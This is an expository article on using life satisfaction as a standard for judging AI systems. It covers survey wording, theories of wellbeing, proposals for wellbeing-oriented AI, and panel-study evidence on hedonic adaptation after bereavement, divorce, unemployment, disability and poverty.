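# Hedonic adaptation and life satisfaction as a standard for judging AI

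## Life satisfaction as a proposed standard for AI

Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their own life, which surveys usually record as a number from 0 to 10. Researchers group it with affect, the pleasant and unpleasant feelings people have from moment to moment or day to day, and call the two subjective wellbeing. Many governments now collect data on subjective wellbeing alongside income and employment. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) want to judge AI systems in a similar way, by whether the people who live with them fare well.

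Life satisfaction is easy to collect and familiar to officials, which makes it a natural standard to propose for judging AI. But people who suffer a loss often report nearly the same satisfaction some years later as they did before it. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, the return of feelings or reported satisfaction toward an earlier level after circumstances have changed. An AI system might therefore leave people worse off and still score well on this measure.

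### What the surveys ask

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes model questions for national statistical offices. The main question in its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The OECD chose the vague "these days" because it wants a considered judgement rather than a reading of the respondent's mood. The other two core questions cover how worthwhile people find the things they do and their average pain over the past week. If a survey has room for only one question, the OECD tells statisticians to keep the one on satisfaction.

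The best-known ranking of countries, in the annual World Happiness Report, uses a different question, the Cantril ladder, which the psychologist Hadley Cantril put to Americans in 1959. Respondents picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst, and say which step they feel they are on now. Gallup, a polling company, now asks the question of more than 100,000 people in some 140 countries and territories in a typical year. The question doesn't mention happiness or satisfaction, which the report's editors consider a strength because the wording translates easily and each respondent decides what a best possible life contains. A drawback of leaving this to respondents, as Prati and Senik (2026) point out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, is that people's idea of the best possible life can shift as the world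 around them changes.

Questions about affect cover a much shorter period. In the OECD's version, people rate how much they felt happy, worried, calm or sad yesterday, from 0 for not at all to 10 for all of the time. Yesterday may have been unusual for any one person, so the OECD recommends these questions only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, and preferably 5,000, where the unusual days average out.

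Amina, an invented survey respondent, is a 41-year-old teacher who likes her pupils and friends, rents a flat that is too small, and once expected to run her own school. She answers 8 to the satisfaction question because she has most of what she cares about from week to week. She puts herself at 5 on the ladder because her best possible life would include a headship and a house. She rates her worry yesterday at 9 and her calm at 1 because she sat in a hospital corridor while her mother had a scan. All of these answers are accurate. If an AI assistant helped her find a mortgage she could afford, her ladder score would probably rise most. If a conversation with it had steadied her on the evening before the scan, her worry would have been lower, but her satisfaction and ladder scores might have been the same. Anyone who wants to judge the assistant by Amina's wellbeing therefore has to choose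 which question to use.

Real respondents also answer the two questions differently. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares three global surveys, in two of which the same people answered both the satisfaction question and the ladder. The two answers had a correlation of 0.63 in the Gallup World Poll and 0.56 in the Global Flourishing Study, a 22-country survey of 2023. Either answer therefore accounts for only about 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the other. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, since people do not answer even one question identically on two occasions. Among the 22 countries, Egypt comes near the top on satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder.

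The rest of the comparison does not support the conclusion that the two questions simply measure different things. Rankings by the satisfaction question alone differ sharply between surveys, and Egypt's satisfaction ranking in the older World Values Survey is close to its *ladder* ranking in the 2023 study. The order and framing of the questions do not explain the pattern in any simple way either. Interviewers in the 2023 study reminded people of the ladder just before asking about satisfaction, yet the country rankings on the two questions agreed less than they did in Gallup's survey, where the questions were far apart in the interview. The relation between people's answers and the circumstances of their lives was more consistent, which is more encouraging for studying how AI use affects satisfaction than for ranking nations.

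However, wording also has an effect. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,581 British adults to five versions of the question and asked them to describe what the top of the scale meant to them. With the original ladder, 17.3% of the words they used concerned power or money. Removing the image of the ladder cut that share by 6 percentage points, and removing both the ladder and the references to "bottom" and "top" cut it by 10.3 points. Researchers normally assume that everyone wants the top step, but when asked which step they would like to be on, fewer than a third of those who saw the original wording chose 10, and the average was 8.4. A designer who built a system to maximize ladder scores would therefore be aiming higher than most of these people chose.

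### Three theories of wellbeing, and a measure

Survey answers are evidence about how well a life is going. What it is for a life to go well is a question for philosophers, who have three main kinds of answer:

- Hedonism: wellbeing consists in pleasure and the absence of pain.
- Desire theories: wellbeing consists in getting what one wants.
- Objective list theories: wellbeing consists in having certain goods, such as knowledge and deep relationships, whatever one happens to feel about them.

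A satisfaction score is a measure and does not belong on this list. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind and Google Research, treats such self-reports as proxies for wellbeing. Wellbeing cannot be observed directly, but a proxy can, and it should rise and fall with wellbeing. A proxy has high "construct validity" when it relates closely to what it stands for. Proxies that are easy to measure often have lower construct validity. The report's example is financial welfare, which is fairly easy to measure but often fails to translate into satisfaction with life.

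Amina's 8 means something different under each theory. A hedonist will want to know whether her considered judgement matches how she feels on ordinary days. For a desire theorist, the number is good evidence if it reflects wishes that have come true, though desire theorists disagree about which wishes count: those she acts on, those she has for her life as a whole, or those she would have if she were fully informed and had time to think. An objective list theorist might take the 8 as a hint that her friendships and work are in order, and would then examine them directly.

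Even a single publication can use a measure that does not match its theory. The World Happiness Report states that things such as health, wealth and relationships are good because they help people to feel good, a view close to hedonism. Yet it ranks countries by the ladder, on which people rate their lives, rather than by questions about feeling. It does so for practical reasons. Answers to the ladder are more stable than reports of emotion, vary more between countries, and reflect the circumstances of a whole life rather than the events of a day.

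### Why designers look for an anchor

Much everyday software learns from what people seem to prefer. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees next, learn from what people click and watch. Chatbot developers collect people's ratings of the chatbot's answers and train the model toward the higher-rated ones. Preferences work as a guide as long as they exist independently of the system, but after months of daily use the system may have shaped them.

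Suppose a man wants to learn the cello and gets an assistant that keeps offering him easier ways to spend an evening. A year later, he no longer wants to learn. Judged by his current wishes, he has lost nothing, but a year ago he would have called this a loss. His current wishes cannot settle the question, because they came from the assistant's influence, which is what we are trying to judge. His earlier wishes are not automatically right either. People often discover things they never knew they would love, and if we always judged by earlier wishes, every such discovery would count as a loss.

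Gabriel and colleagues describe the same difficulty from the developer's side. In a long relationship between user and assistant, they write, it may become hard to tell whether the system has improved someone's wellbeing or the person has adapted to the system, sometimes in ways that make the original wellbeing metrics useless. Commercial pressure makes this worse, because a developer earns more from products that people like and keep using than from products that serve them over many years.

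A designer would therefore like an anchor, a standard for judging AI that should stay fixed while people and AI systems change each other's values. The wishes that people would have under full information and calm reflection might serve, but nobody can observe them, and people may rely on an AI assistant for their information and reflection. An objective list of what makes a life good is fixed by construction, but it raises a political problem because somebody has to write it and then tell people who disagree that they are wrong about their own lives.

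Life satisfaction seems to avoid both problems. The OECD expects its three core questions to take about 60 seconds, and only one of them is about life satisfaction, so asking it takes far less time than most ways of studying a life. People answer for themselves, and nobody has to rank ways of life to use the measure, because a monk and a stockbroker can both answer 9. The World Happiness Report makes this case for the ladder, calling it "democratic" and contrasting it with composite indices, whose variables and weights reflect the interests of the teams that prepare them.

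Governments' use of life satisfaction also lends it respectability. According to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), nearly nine in ten member countries were asking about life satisfaction in representative national household surveys by 2023. Prati and Senik report that 85% of countries with a national wellbeing framework, an official set of indicators that stands beside economic statistics, use life satisfaction. The British Treasury encourages officials to assess a policy's costs and benefits by their effect on life satisfaction. Governments also watch the figures for early warnings, since low satisfaction tends to be followed by worse health and poorer results at work.

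Official use of life satisfaction is a limited precedent for judging AI. The OECD presents subjective wellbeing as one component of wellbeing, for governments to assess alongside income, health, safety, knowledge and social connections. Official bodies rarely treat satisfaction as the sole measure of success, and it would need a larger role than they give it to serve as a standard for AI. The case against it begins with a further requirement, that the standard remain stable even when AI systems can influence what people expect of life.

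### Who has proposed wellbeing as an aim for AI

The idea that AI should serve wellbeing is older than today's chatbots, and its proponents seldom mean life satisfaction alone. In design research, it grew out of positive design and positive computing, two movements whose members wanted technology to measurably improve people's lives as well as function well. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) argues that every part of an AI system, from the algorithm to the interface and the company's own targets, should work toward the single aim of enhancing wellbeing. The paper describes wellbeing as having many facets that vary with the setting, and acknowledges that it is hard to measure. One obstacle it lists is that wellbeing changes slowly, while developers adjust their systems in fast cycles.

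They also collect remarks from people in the industry. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), said publicly in 2018 that wellbeing should be the goal of AI, and Jan Leike, then a leader of safety research at OpenAI, told an interviewer that developers should optimise AI for "flourishing". The terms "wellbeing" and "flourishing" do not refer to a specific survey question.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, issued a more concrete document, IEEE 7010, in 2020, and IEEE (2020) lists it as active. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who sat on the working group but wrote in their own names, describe the process in *IEEE 7010*. An organisation first sets out what its system does, who uses it and who else it might affect, and interviews some of those people. It then builds a dashboard of indicators from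 twelve domains, including affect, health, work, education, community, government and the environment, and records where each indicator comes from and why it chose it. Finally, it collects figures before and after the system comes into use. The indicators include objective measures as well as people's own reports, so the dashboard could show reported satisfaction rising while health falls. IEEE 7010 is a "recommended practice", a grade below IEEE's strictest kind of standard. A follow-on project, IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, widens the aim further to include ecological sustainability.

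Gabriel and colleagues suggest that assistants may need to gather users' own reports of how fulfilled and satisfied they feel, along with objective data such as income and health. They do not trust any one of these measures alone, and they advise developers to start with a rich set of proxies, revise it with the people affected, and avoid fitting a system too closely to a simplified objective.

In *Positive Alignment*, the broadest and most recent proposal, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, has concentrated on preventing harm and needs a second programme that aims at human flourishing. The paper's sixteen contributors include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the research they draw on, life satisfaction is only one part of flourishing, alongside physical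 and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and close relationships. They warn against systems that treat wellbeing "as a single objective to maximize", because such a system could impose one idea of the good life on everyone. Instead, they would let individuals and communities decide which goals a system pursues. This protects people from paternalism, but it makes the system's goals depend on their preferences again, and the man who gave up the cello would presumably choose an assistant much like the one he has.

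## Hedonic adaptation: how far satisfaction recovers after a loss

The case against life satisfaction as an anchor assumes that people's reported satisfaction returns to about its earlier level after a loss. If it did so quickly and for everyone, a designer could learn very little from a satisfaction score about what people had gained or lost over the years. For about thirty years, psychologists believed that people recovered in roughly this way. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, describe how this belief lost support in the 2000s, once researchers could follow large numbers of people through marriages, bereavements and job losses.

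### From lifted weights to the hedonic treadmill

The idea of hedonic adaptation comes from research on perception. A ten-kilo box feels heavy to a filing clerk and light to a furniture mover. In 1948 the psychologist Harry Helson proposed a mathematical model of such differences. In his model, each person has an adaptation level, the stimulus that feels neutral to them, which equals a weighted average (strictly, a geometric mean) of the stimuli they have met before. Every new stimulus enters the average, so a clerk who takes a job in a warehouse will eventually find the box light. Helson thought the model would hold for other kinds of experience too.

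In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied the idea of adaptation to pleasure. A pay rise pleases people because it is better than what they are used to, but they soon get used to it. People also compare their pay with what their colleagues earn and with how the rest of their life is going, and Brickman and Campbell thought the comparison with other people especially powerful. On this view nobody stays satisfied without a constant supply of new and better things, which is why they spoke of a hedonic treadmill. They drew some odd conclusions, including that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", since almost everything afterwards would compare well. The theory also implied that no policy could make a population happier for long.

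In 1999 Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein wrote the process as two short equations, which make it easier to see what there is to disagree about:

AL(t) = a · X(t−1) + (1 − a) · AL(t−1)

u(t) = c + f(X(t) − AL(t))

X is the person's circumstances at a given time, and AL is the level they are used to. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast AL adjusts to X. The person's feeling, u, depends on the gap between X and AL, which f converts into feeling, and on a constant c, the part of the feeling that remains no matter how used to their circumstances they become.

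Suppose a man's mobility has been 10 for years, on some scale, and an accident cuts it to 4. Each year, the standard he is used to moves halfway toward his current mobility. His feelings equal his mobility minus that standard, plus c, the lasting effect of his condition. If c is zero, his feelings are at −6 in the first year, −3 in the second, −1.5 in the third and −0.75 in the fourth. By then he feels nearly as he did before the accident, though he walks no better. If c is −2 after the accident, because poor mobility is bad for him however long he lives with it, his feelings improve by the same amount each year but settle at −2. The original treadmill theory amounts to the claim that c is zero for every circumstance, and much of the later research can be read as a test of that claim, one event at a time.

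Frederick and Loewenstein also allowed for feelings to fade through desensitisation, in which a person comes to mind differences in mobility less, wherever his standard lies. A more recent model by Kennon Sheldon, Sonja Lyubomirsky and colleagues, built mainly for good events, gives a large role to the aspiration level, the standard against which people judge their circumstances. A person who spends a pay rise on dinners at one good restaurant enjoys each dinner less than the last, and also starts to expect restaurants to be that good. Variety and deliberate appreciation slow both changes. A satisfaction score alone cannot distinguish these processes, and it can also recover because people have changed what they mean by the numbers.

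Brickman and Campbell expected everyone to return to a neutral level of wellbeing after good or bad events. Most people, however, say that they are fairly satisfied, and some are consistently more satisfied than others. A set point, meaning a level of wellbeing particular to each person to which they return, fits both facts. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen introduced the term in 1996 after studying twins. They estimated that 80 percent of the variation in the stable part of wellbeing is heritable, and found that a person's wellbeing was easier to predict from their twin's than from their own social and economic circumstances. They suggested that trying to be happier may be as futile as trying to be taller.

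Lykken and Tellegen's data could not support so strong a conclusion, because they assumed that the set point stays the same after a major event and had no way to test this. Heritability also describes differences within a particular population, so genes account for more of those differences where people live in similar circumstances, even if the genes have the same effect as elsewhere. Luhmann and Intelisano put the average heritability of wellbeing at 30 to 40 percent across studies, and the higher figures apply only to its long-term component. They also report that the correlation between two measurements of a person's wellbeing falls as the years between them increase, and levels off at about 0.30, compared with about 0.60 for personality. People's ranking in satisfaction is therefore much less stable than their ranking in a personality trait such as extraversion.

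### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is a study that Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published in 1978. They compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people left paraplegic by accidents, and 22 controls who had not recently had a major change in their lives. The accident victims rated themselves less happy than both other groups, although the study is often retold as finding that they were as happy as the winners. Their average rating was 0.75 standard deviations below that of the controls, a statistically significant difference. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average accident victim was less happy than about three quarters of the controls.

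The retelling probably grew out of a remark in the paper that the victims were happier than "might have been expected". The researchers meant that the victims' average was above the midpoint of the scale. Most people in most surveys place themselves above the midpoint, so an average just over it would be a poor result for almost any group. In the German data that Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) analyse in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, more than 80 percent of answers are above the midpoint.

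The finding about the winners is also weak because the sample was small. They were slightly happier than the controls, but not significantly so. With 22 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant, so winning could have brought a moderate, lasting gain that the study had little chance of detecting.

The 1978 study did not measure how happy its participants had been beforehand, which matters more than the size of the groups. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) points out that people with spinal-cord injuries may have been young, active athletes with unusually high wellbeing before the accident. In that case, their happiness fell further than the comparison with the controls suggests. If they had been less happy than average, it fell less.

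A 1982 study by Roxane Silver observed adaptation more directly, following people with spinal-cord injuries from the first to the eighth week after the accident. In the first week their negative emotions were stronger than their positive ones, and by the eighth week this had reversed. But eight weeks is a short time, and Silver too had no measurement from before the accident, so her results show that people's mood improved but not whether it returned to its earlier level.

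### What panel surveys add

A panel survey interviews the same people repeatedly, usually once a year. When some of them marry, lose a job or lose a partner, researchers can compare their answers from before and after. Much of the evidence on adaptation comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has asked its members every year since 1984 how satisfied they are with their lives, all things considered, on a scale from 0 to 10.

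Panel studies lose participants over time. Lucas and colleagues report that an average of 6.2 percent of those who joined in 1984 dropped out each year. At that rate, about half would be gone after eleven years if nobody came back. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they can only guess how the people who left adapted. If the people who cope worst with a loss are the most likely to stop answering surveys, panels will overstate recovery.

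Clark and colleagues used the answers of West Germans from 1984 to 2003, more than 130,000 yearly interviews with people aged 16 to 60. Their method begins from each person's own usual level. Suppose Amina, the teacher who answers 8, and a colleague who always answers 6 both lose their jobs, and the next year answer 7 and 5. A single survey would show that Amina without work is more satisfied than her colleague was with it. The method gives each person a constant for their usual level and so finds what the two have in common, a drop of one point. For unemployment the equation is:

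LS(i,t) = α(i) + β·X(i,t) + θ0·U0(i,t) + θ1·U1(i,t) + … + θ5·U5(i,t) + ε(i,t)

LS is the life satisfaction of person i in year t, α is that person's constant, X stands for other factors that may have changed, such as age, income and health, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. U0 equals 1 if the person is in the first year of unemployment and 0 otherwise, U1 does the same for the second year, and so on up to U5, which covers five years or more. People adapt if the coefficients θ shrink toward zero in the later years, and do not if they stay about equally negative. Clark and colleagues call adaptation complete when they cannot distinguish the later coefficients from zero. That is weaker evidence than "complete" suggests, because the test depends partly on how many people are left to study. The data contain 1,089 observations of men in their first year of unemployment and only 39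 of men in their fifth.

A separate regression covers the years before the event and shows why a single earlier measurement is not enough. In the year before a divorce, men are already 0.49 points below their usual level, so a researcher who used that year as the baseline would conclude that divorce makes men happier. Women are 0.53 points down in the year before they lose a partner, presumably in many cases because the partner is already ill. Psychologists call this anticipation, as distinct from selection, in which certain kinds of people are more likely to meet certain events. Unhappy people more often become unemployed, for example, and happy people more often marry. The personal constant removes this kind of selection only to the extent that people's usual levels stay the same. It does not correct for a decline in satisfaction that begins for some other reason and then leads to the divorce.

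The table gives Clark and colleagues' estimates for all six events they studied, in points on the 0–10 scale, for men and then for women. An asterisk marks a figure that is statistically different from zero at the 5 percent level. The rows for marriage, divorce, widowhood and unemployment cover only people who remain in that state.

| Event | Last year before | First year | Third year | Five years or more |
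|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.32* / +0.20* | +0.31* / +0.39* | +0.02 / −0.01 | −0.08 / −0.16* |
| Divorce | −0.49* / −0.02 | −0.07 / −0.05 | +0.21 / −0.05 | +0.56* / +0.30* |
| Widowhood | −0.14 / −0.53* | −1.02* / −1.02* | −0.27 / 0.00 | +0.31* / +0.32* |
| Birth of a child | +0.10* / +0.20* | +0.06 / +0.18* | −0.16* / −0.20* | −0.06 / −0.05 |
| Layoff | −0.16* / −0.14 | −0.25* / −0.14* | +0.01 / +0.08 | +0.06 / 0.00 |
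| Unemployment | −0.27* / −0.23* | −0.76* / −0.53* | −0.59* / −0.34* | −0.52* / −0.15 |

### Marriage, divorce and widowhood

Marriage closely follows the hedonic treadmill pattern. Satisfaction rises before the wedding, peaks around it and returns to its usual level by the third year. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, which summarises work by Richard Lucas on German and British panels, gives a similar period of a couple of years.

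Marriage may have a lasting effect even if satisfaction returns to its old level. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a 2012 study in which Stevie Yap, Ivana Anusic and Lucas matched people who married with similar people who stayed single. The married people's satisfaction returned to its earlier level, as in other studies, but the single people's satisfaction had meanwhile fallen below theirs. Satisfaction tends to decline at that age, and marriage seems to have kept people more satisfied than they would otherwise have been. The same reasoning applies to losses. If a person's satisfaction would have risen over the next ten years, a return to the old level after a bad event still leaves them worse off than they would have been. Few studies have a control group to check this, so most figures for "recovery" measure a return to the earlier level, not to the level people would have reached without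 the loss.

Divorce is the event researchers disagree about most. Clark and colleagues find that people adapt to it quickly and completely, and that those who divorced five or more years ago are more satisfied than before. But their method makes the later years look better than they should. It compares the years after a divorce with all earlier years, including the unhappy ones just before the marriage ended. It also estimates the effect of marriage separately, at about 0.19 points in their unemployment results, so part of the satisfaction a divorced person loses is attributed to no longer being married rather than to the divorce.

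Other models of the same German data show less recovery. Mancini, Bonanno and Clark (2011) report that Lucas and his co-workers used hierarchical models, which estimate a trajectory for each person as well as the average one, and found that adaptation to divorce, widowhood and unemployment was never complete. A review, *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, also lists divorce among the events associated with lasting changes. But in British data, Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald found that people more than recovered from divorce. PsyPost's *Happiness and life events*, a report on a further analysis of German data, describes the effect of divorce as neutral or unclear. A divorce can end a bad marriage or a good one, so there may be no stable average effect.

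The death of a partner lowers satisfaction by about one point for both sexes, the largest immediate effect in Clark and colleagues' results. By the second year the drop has shrunk to 0.21 points for men and 0.32 for women, and by the third it is zero for women. The estimates for men come from only 123 widowers. Reviews of the wider literature describe a slower recovery. McGinnis (2018), in *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife*, summarises Lucas's work on widowhood as a gradual recovery over about seven years, which may still be incomplete. Asselmann and Specht (2023), in *Dramatic effects but fast adaptation*, used the German panel again, with 989 people who had lost a partner and 276 who had lost a child, and found large effects followed by fast adaptation. The studies agree that satisfaction falls steeply and then mostly recovers, but differ on whether this takes two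 years or closer to seven.

### Unemployment and disability

Unemployment is the clearest exception to hedonic adaptation. Men who remain out of work report life satisfaction 0.76 points below their usual level in the first year, 0.78 in the second and 0.85 in the fifth. In the same regression, men's satisfaction is 0.82 points lower in a year with major health problems. The effect of unemployment on women is smaller, and after four years Clark and colleagues can no longer distinguish it from zero, though by then they have only a few dozen observations.

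A layoff lowers men's life satisfaction by a quarter of a point in the year it happens, and the effect is gone two years later. Clark and colleagues' regressions hold income and employment status constant, so this figure captures only the effect of the dismissal itself. People seem to get over a dismissal, but men who then fail to find work do not get used to being without it. In the equations above, c looks close to zero for the dismissal and well below zero for the lack of a job.

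Whether people return to their earlier satisfaction after finding work again is less certain. *The Emotional Timeline of Unemployment* cites several studies in which they did not, an effect economists call scarring. PsyPost, by contrast, quotes a researcher who found "relatively small and transient decreases to happiness" after unemployment in Germany, with larger ones in the 1990s and early 2000s, when jobs were scarcer. This may not contradict Clark and colleagues, who followed people who stayed unemployed and warned that a study of everyone who loses a job would show more of a rebound, since many of those people soon work again. Their data also end in 2003, so they cover much of the period in which the researcher quoted by PsyPost found larger decreases.

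McGinnis reports the same group's finding that wellbeing falls immediately and drastically after both moderate and severe disability. Recovery is slow and may never be complete, particularly for people with severe disabilities. Luhmann and Intelisano's review of the panel studies also lists disability, with unemployment, among the events after which changes are "more permanent". Clark and colleagues did not study disability as an event, but they recorded health. Women's satisfaction was 0.88 points lower in years when they reported major health problems than in years when they reported none, and 0.28 points lower in years with medium problems.

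PsyBlog's *This Is How Long Sadness Lasts After A Major Life Event* describes an Australian study of 14,000 people in which the deepest falls in wellbeing followed the death of a partner or child, a separation, a large financial loss or a health shock. One of the researchers says that even after these events people recovered, on average, by around four years. But many people who have a health shock get better, and their satisfaction may rise because their health has improved rather than because they have adapted. An average that includes them is therefore little evidence of how far people with a permanent disability recover their satisfaction.

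In *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics*, Groß, Haffa and Möhring (2026) combined Australian data from 2002 to 2022 with German data from 2007 to 2021, covering 98,224 people. They separated events that people's own behaviour and relationships help to bring about, such as divorce and job loss, from events largely outside their control, such as bereavement. Events in the first group predicted a fall in satisfaction in both countries. Those in the second had no consistent effect over two years, which fits the older finding that people mostly adapt to them.

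People's satisfaction also predicted whether a divorce or job loss would follow, so it is hard to say how much of the lasting harm comes from the event and how much from existing problems. Groß and colleagues caution that their division of events is a convenience for analysis. It classes job loss as partly the person's own doing, and a worker whose factory has closed would hardly agree. Adding up events of each kind hides differences between, say, a divorce and a dismissal, which Clark and colleagues' results suggest are large.

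### Satisfaction and mood after the same event

Nearly all of this evidence concerns life satisfaction. The largest synthesis of longitudinal studies, *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012), combined data from 188 publications, covering 313 samples and 65,911 people. It examined marriage, divorce, bereavement, childbirth, unemployment, re-employment, retirement and relocation. Most of these events had a stronger effect on life satisfaction than on affect (mood and emotion), and the effect on life satisfaction was more consistent across samples. This is evidence against the idea that mood is the more sensitive measure because people can talk themselves into saying that life is fine. The supposed desirability of an event did not explain its effect.

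Spahni et al. (2015) take from the meta-analysis that bereavement initially has a worse impact on people's judgement of their lives than on their feelings, and that the impact on judgement lasts longer. According to Luhmann and Intelisano, satisfaction and affect even move in opposite directions after the birth of a child.

The evidence on unemployment is mixed. Lawes et al., in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, measured wellbeing during the first months of unemployment, partly through experience sampling, which asks people at intervals how they feel at that moment. They found no immediate effect on affect or on the sense that life has meaning and purpose. However, *The Emotional Timeline of Unemployment* cites research in which unemployed people did not return to their earlier levels of affect.

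The meta-analysis therefore gives life satisfaction some support as a standard. If people who have lost a job are about as cheerful from day to day as before but judge their lives to be worse, their judgement reflects a loss that their mood does not. However, Luhmann and Intelisano note that few longitudinal studies have measured affect, so the comparison has much less data on affect than on life satisfaction. Wellbeing also varies most in the first weeks and months after an event, and yearly interviews mostly miss that period.

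### Averages and individual lives

After a bereavement, life satisfaction recovers on average within two to seven years, depending on the study. After a divorce, whether it recovers depends on the statistical model. Men who stay unemployed do not recover, and people with severe disabilities probably recover only in part. All of these findings are about satisfaction before and after an event, so they leave out people who have been poor all their lives and have no earlier level to return to.

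Even when average satisfaction recovers, many individuals do not. Lucas and colleagues studied changes in marital status among more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. On average, people reacted and then moved back toward their old level of satisfaction. But those who had reacted strongly were still far from that level years later, and many people's satisfaction moved in the opposite direction from what adaptation theory predicts. Mancini and colleagues similarly report that, after bereavement, people with the largest early drop took much longer to recover.

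An average can hide serious and lasting losses. If eight of ten widowed people end up half a point more satisfied than they were before, and the other two end up two points less satisfied, the average change is zero and a regression would show complete adaptation. These numbers are invented, but Luhmann and Intelisano cite several long-term studies in which most people's satisfaction was stable and about 20 percent had significant and lasting increases or decreases. The average for a whole country, or for all the users of a product, can likewise stay level for years while a sizeable minority move lastingly up or down.

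Researchers have had some success identifying the people set-point theory fits best. In Groß and colleagues' data, people who exercised at least once a week had a smaller fall in satisfaction over two years after events such as divorce or job loss. But over one year, satisfaction fell after events like bereavement only among those who exercised.

In *Resilience of self-reported life satisfaction*, Kubiszewski, Zakariyya and colleagues (2020) measured how much life satisfaction answers varied from year to year for each of 12,643 Australians who had answered the question in at least eight years. The typical standard deviation was 0.87 among people whose average was 6.5 or higher, and 1.96 among those who averaged 4.4 or less. They conclude that set-point theory applies better to people who are already satisfied. The scale may explain part of the difference, since someone who usually answers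 9 can rise by only one point. The measure also does not show whether a person whose answers varied a lot had recovered from a loss or was simply less consistent. Still, a welfare standard should serve the least satisfied people best, and a single year's answer is least reliable as a guide to how they usually feel about their lives.

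## Satisfaction reports in poverty and during economic growth

The satisfaction scores of people who have been poor all their lives may not reflect how they live. A woman who has never had enough to eat might answer 7 because she never expected more. If many poor people answered this way, satisfaction scores would give a designer little reason to build an AI system that helped them get food. Economic growth raises a similar problem, since people in growing countries have far more than their grandparents had but often report about the same satisfaction.

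### Lasting deprivation

In 1944, a year after a famine killed at least two million people in Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people's health in Singur, near Calcutta. The economist Amartya Sen later drew attention to the answers of widows and widowers. Of the widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal, so they are very unlikely to have been that much healthier than the widowers.

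The survey's interviewers asked about health, not satisfaction with life, and recorded what people told them. A widow who had gone hungry for years may have thought her condition normal, or she may have known she was ill and seen no point in telling an official. Only in the first case had her own view of her life adapted. In a 2002 article in the *British Medical Journal*, Sen described a similar pattern across Indian states. People in Kerala, who live unusually long, report far more illness than people in Bihar, who die much younger. People in Kerala also have more schooling and more contact with doctors, so they may be better at recognising illness. Both comparisons show that people's reports can be a poor guide to the condition they are asked about, but neither shows that poor people think their lives are going well.

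In interviews for a 2001 paper, Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener asked 83 poor people in Calcutta how satisfied they were. The average was 1.93 on a scale where 1 meant dissatisfied, 2 neutral and 3 satisfied. People sleeping on the street averaged about 1.6, sex workers about 1.8 and slum dwellers about 2.2, while a group of middle-class students in the same city averaged about 2.4.

Groups with harder lives reported less satisfaction, as expected if the answers reflect deprivation. The size of the gaps is harder to interpret, because the slum dwellers scored only about 0.2 points below students with far better prospects. On average, the people interviewed were also satisfied with particular parts of their lives, such as their families and friends, and the researchers thought that close relationships explained much of this. A contented slum dweller may therefore have been reporting something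 good about her life without having lowered her standards. The sample is small and a three-point scale is coarse, so the study cannot show how much of the satisfaction came from good things in people's lives and how much from lowered standards.

Carol Graham, an economist at the Brookings Institution, popularised the phrase "happy peasants and miserable millionaires" for very poor people who report being happy and much richer people who do not. She and Stefano Pettinato had followed about 500 households in Peru through the 1990s and compared their incomes with how they judged their own progress. Nearly half of the people whose incomes had risen most said their economic situation had got worse. Graham thinks low expectations help explain the peasants' answers, and that people find it easier to get used to steady hardship than to uncertainty.

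Her peasants and millionaires are exceptions, however. In nearly every country she has studied, richer people report more happiness on average than poorer people. Answers also depend on the question asked. In Afghanistan in 2009, her respondents reported more happiness than the world average but placed themselves below the world average on the Cantril ladder.

Panel surveys allow a stricter test of adaptation to poverty. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi ran such a test in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), using data on almost 54,000 people in the German panel that supplied much of the evidence on bereavement and unemployment. Satisfaction fell when people's incomes dropped below the poverty line, fell further the poorer they became, and showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor. Clark and his colleagues also looked for a route into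 poverty after which people did adapt, and found none.

This result, like the one for men who stay unemployed, counts against the idea that people get used to anything. But a German below the poverty line lives among richer people and has usually been better off before. Someone born into a village where everyone is poor can make neither comparison, and panel studies of people who *become* poor can't show how such a person would rate their life. The best evidence on that question comes from comparing countries.

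### The gap between poor and rich countries

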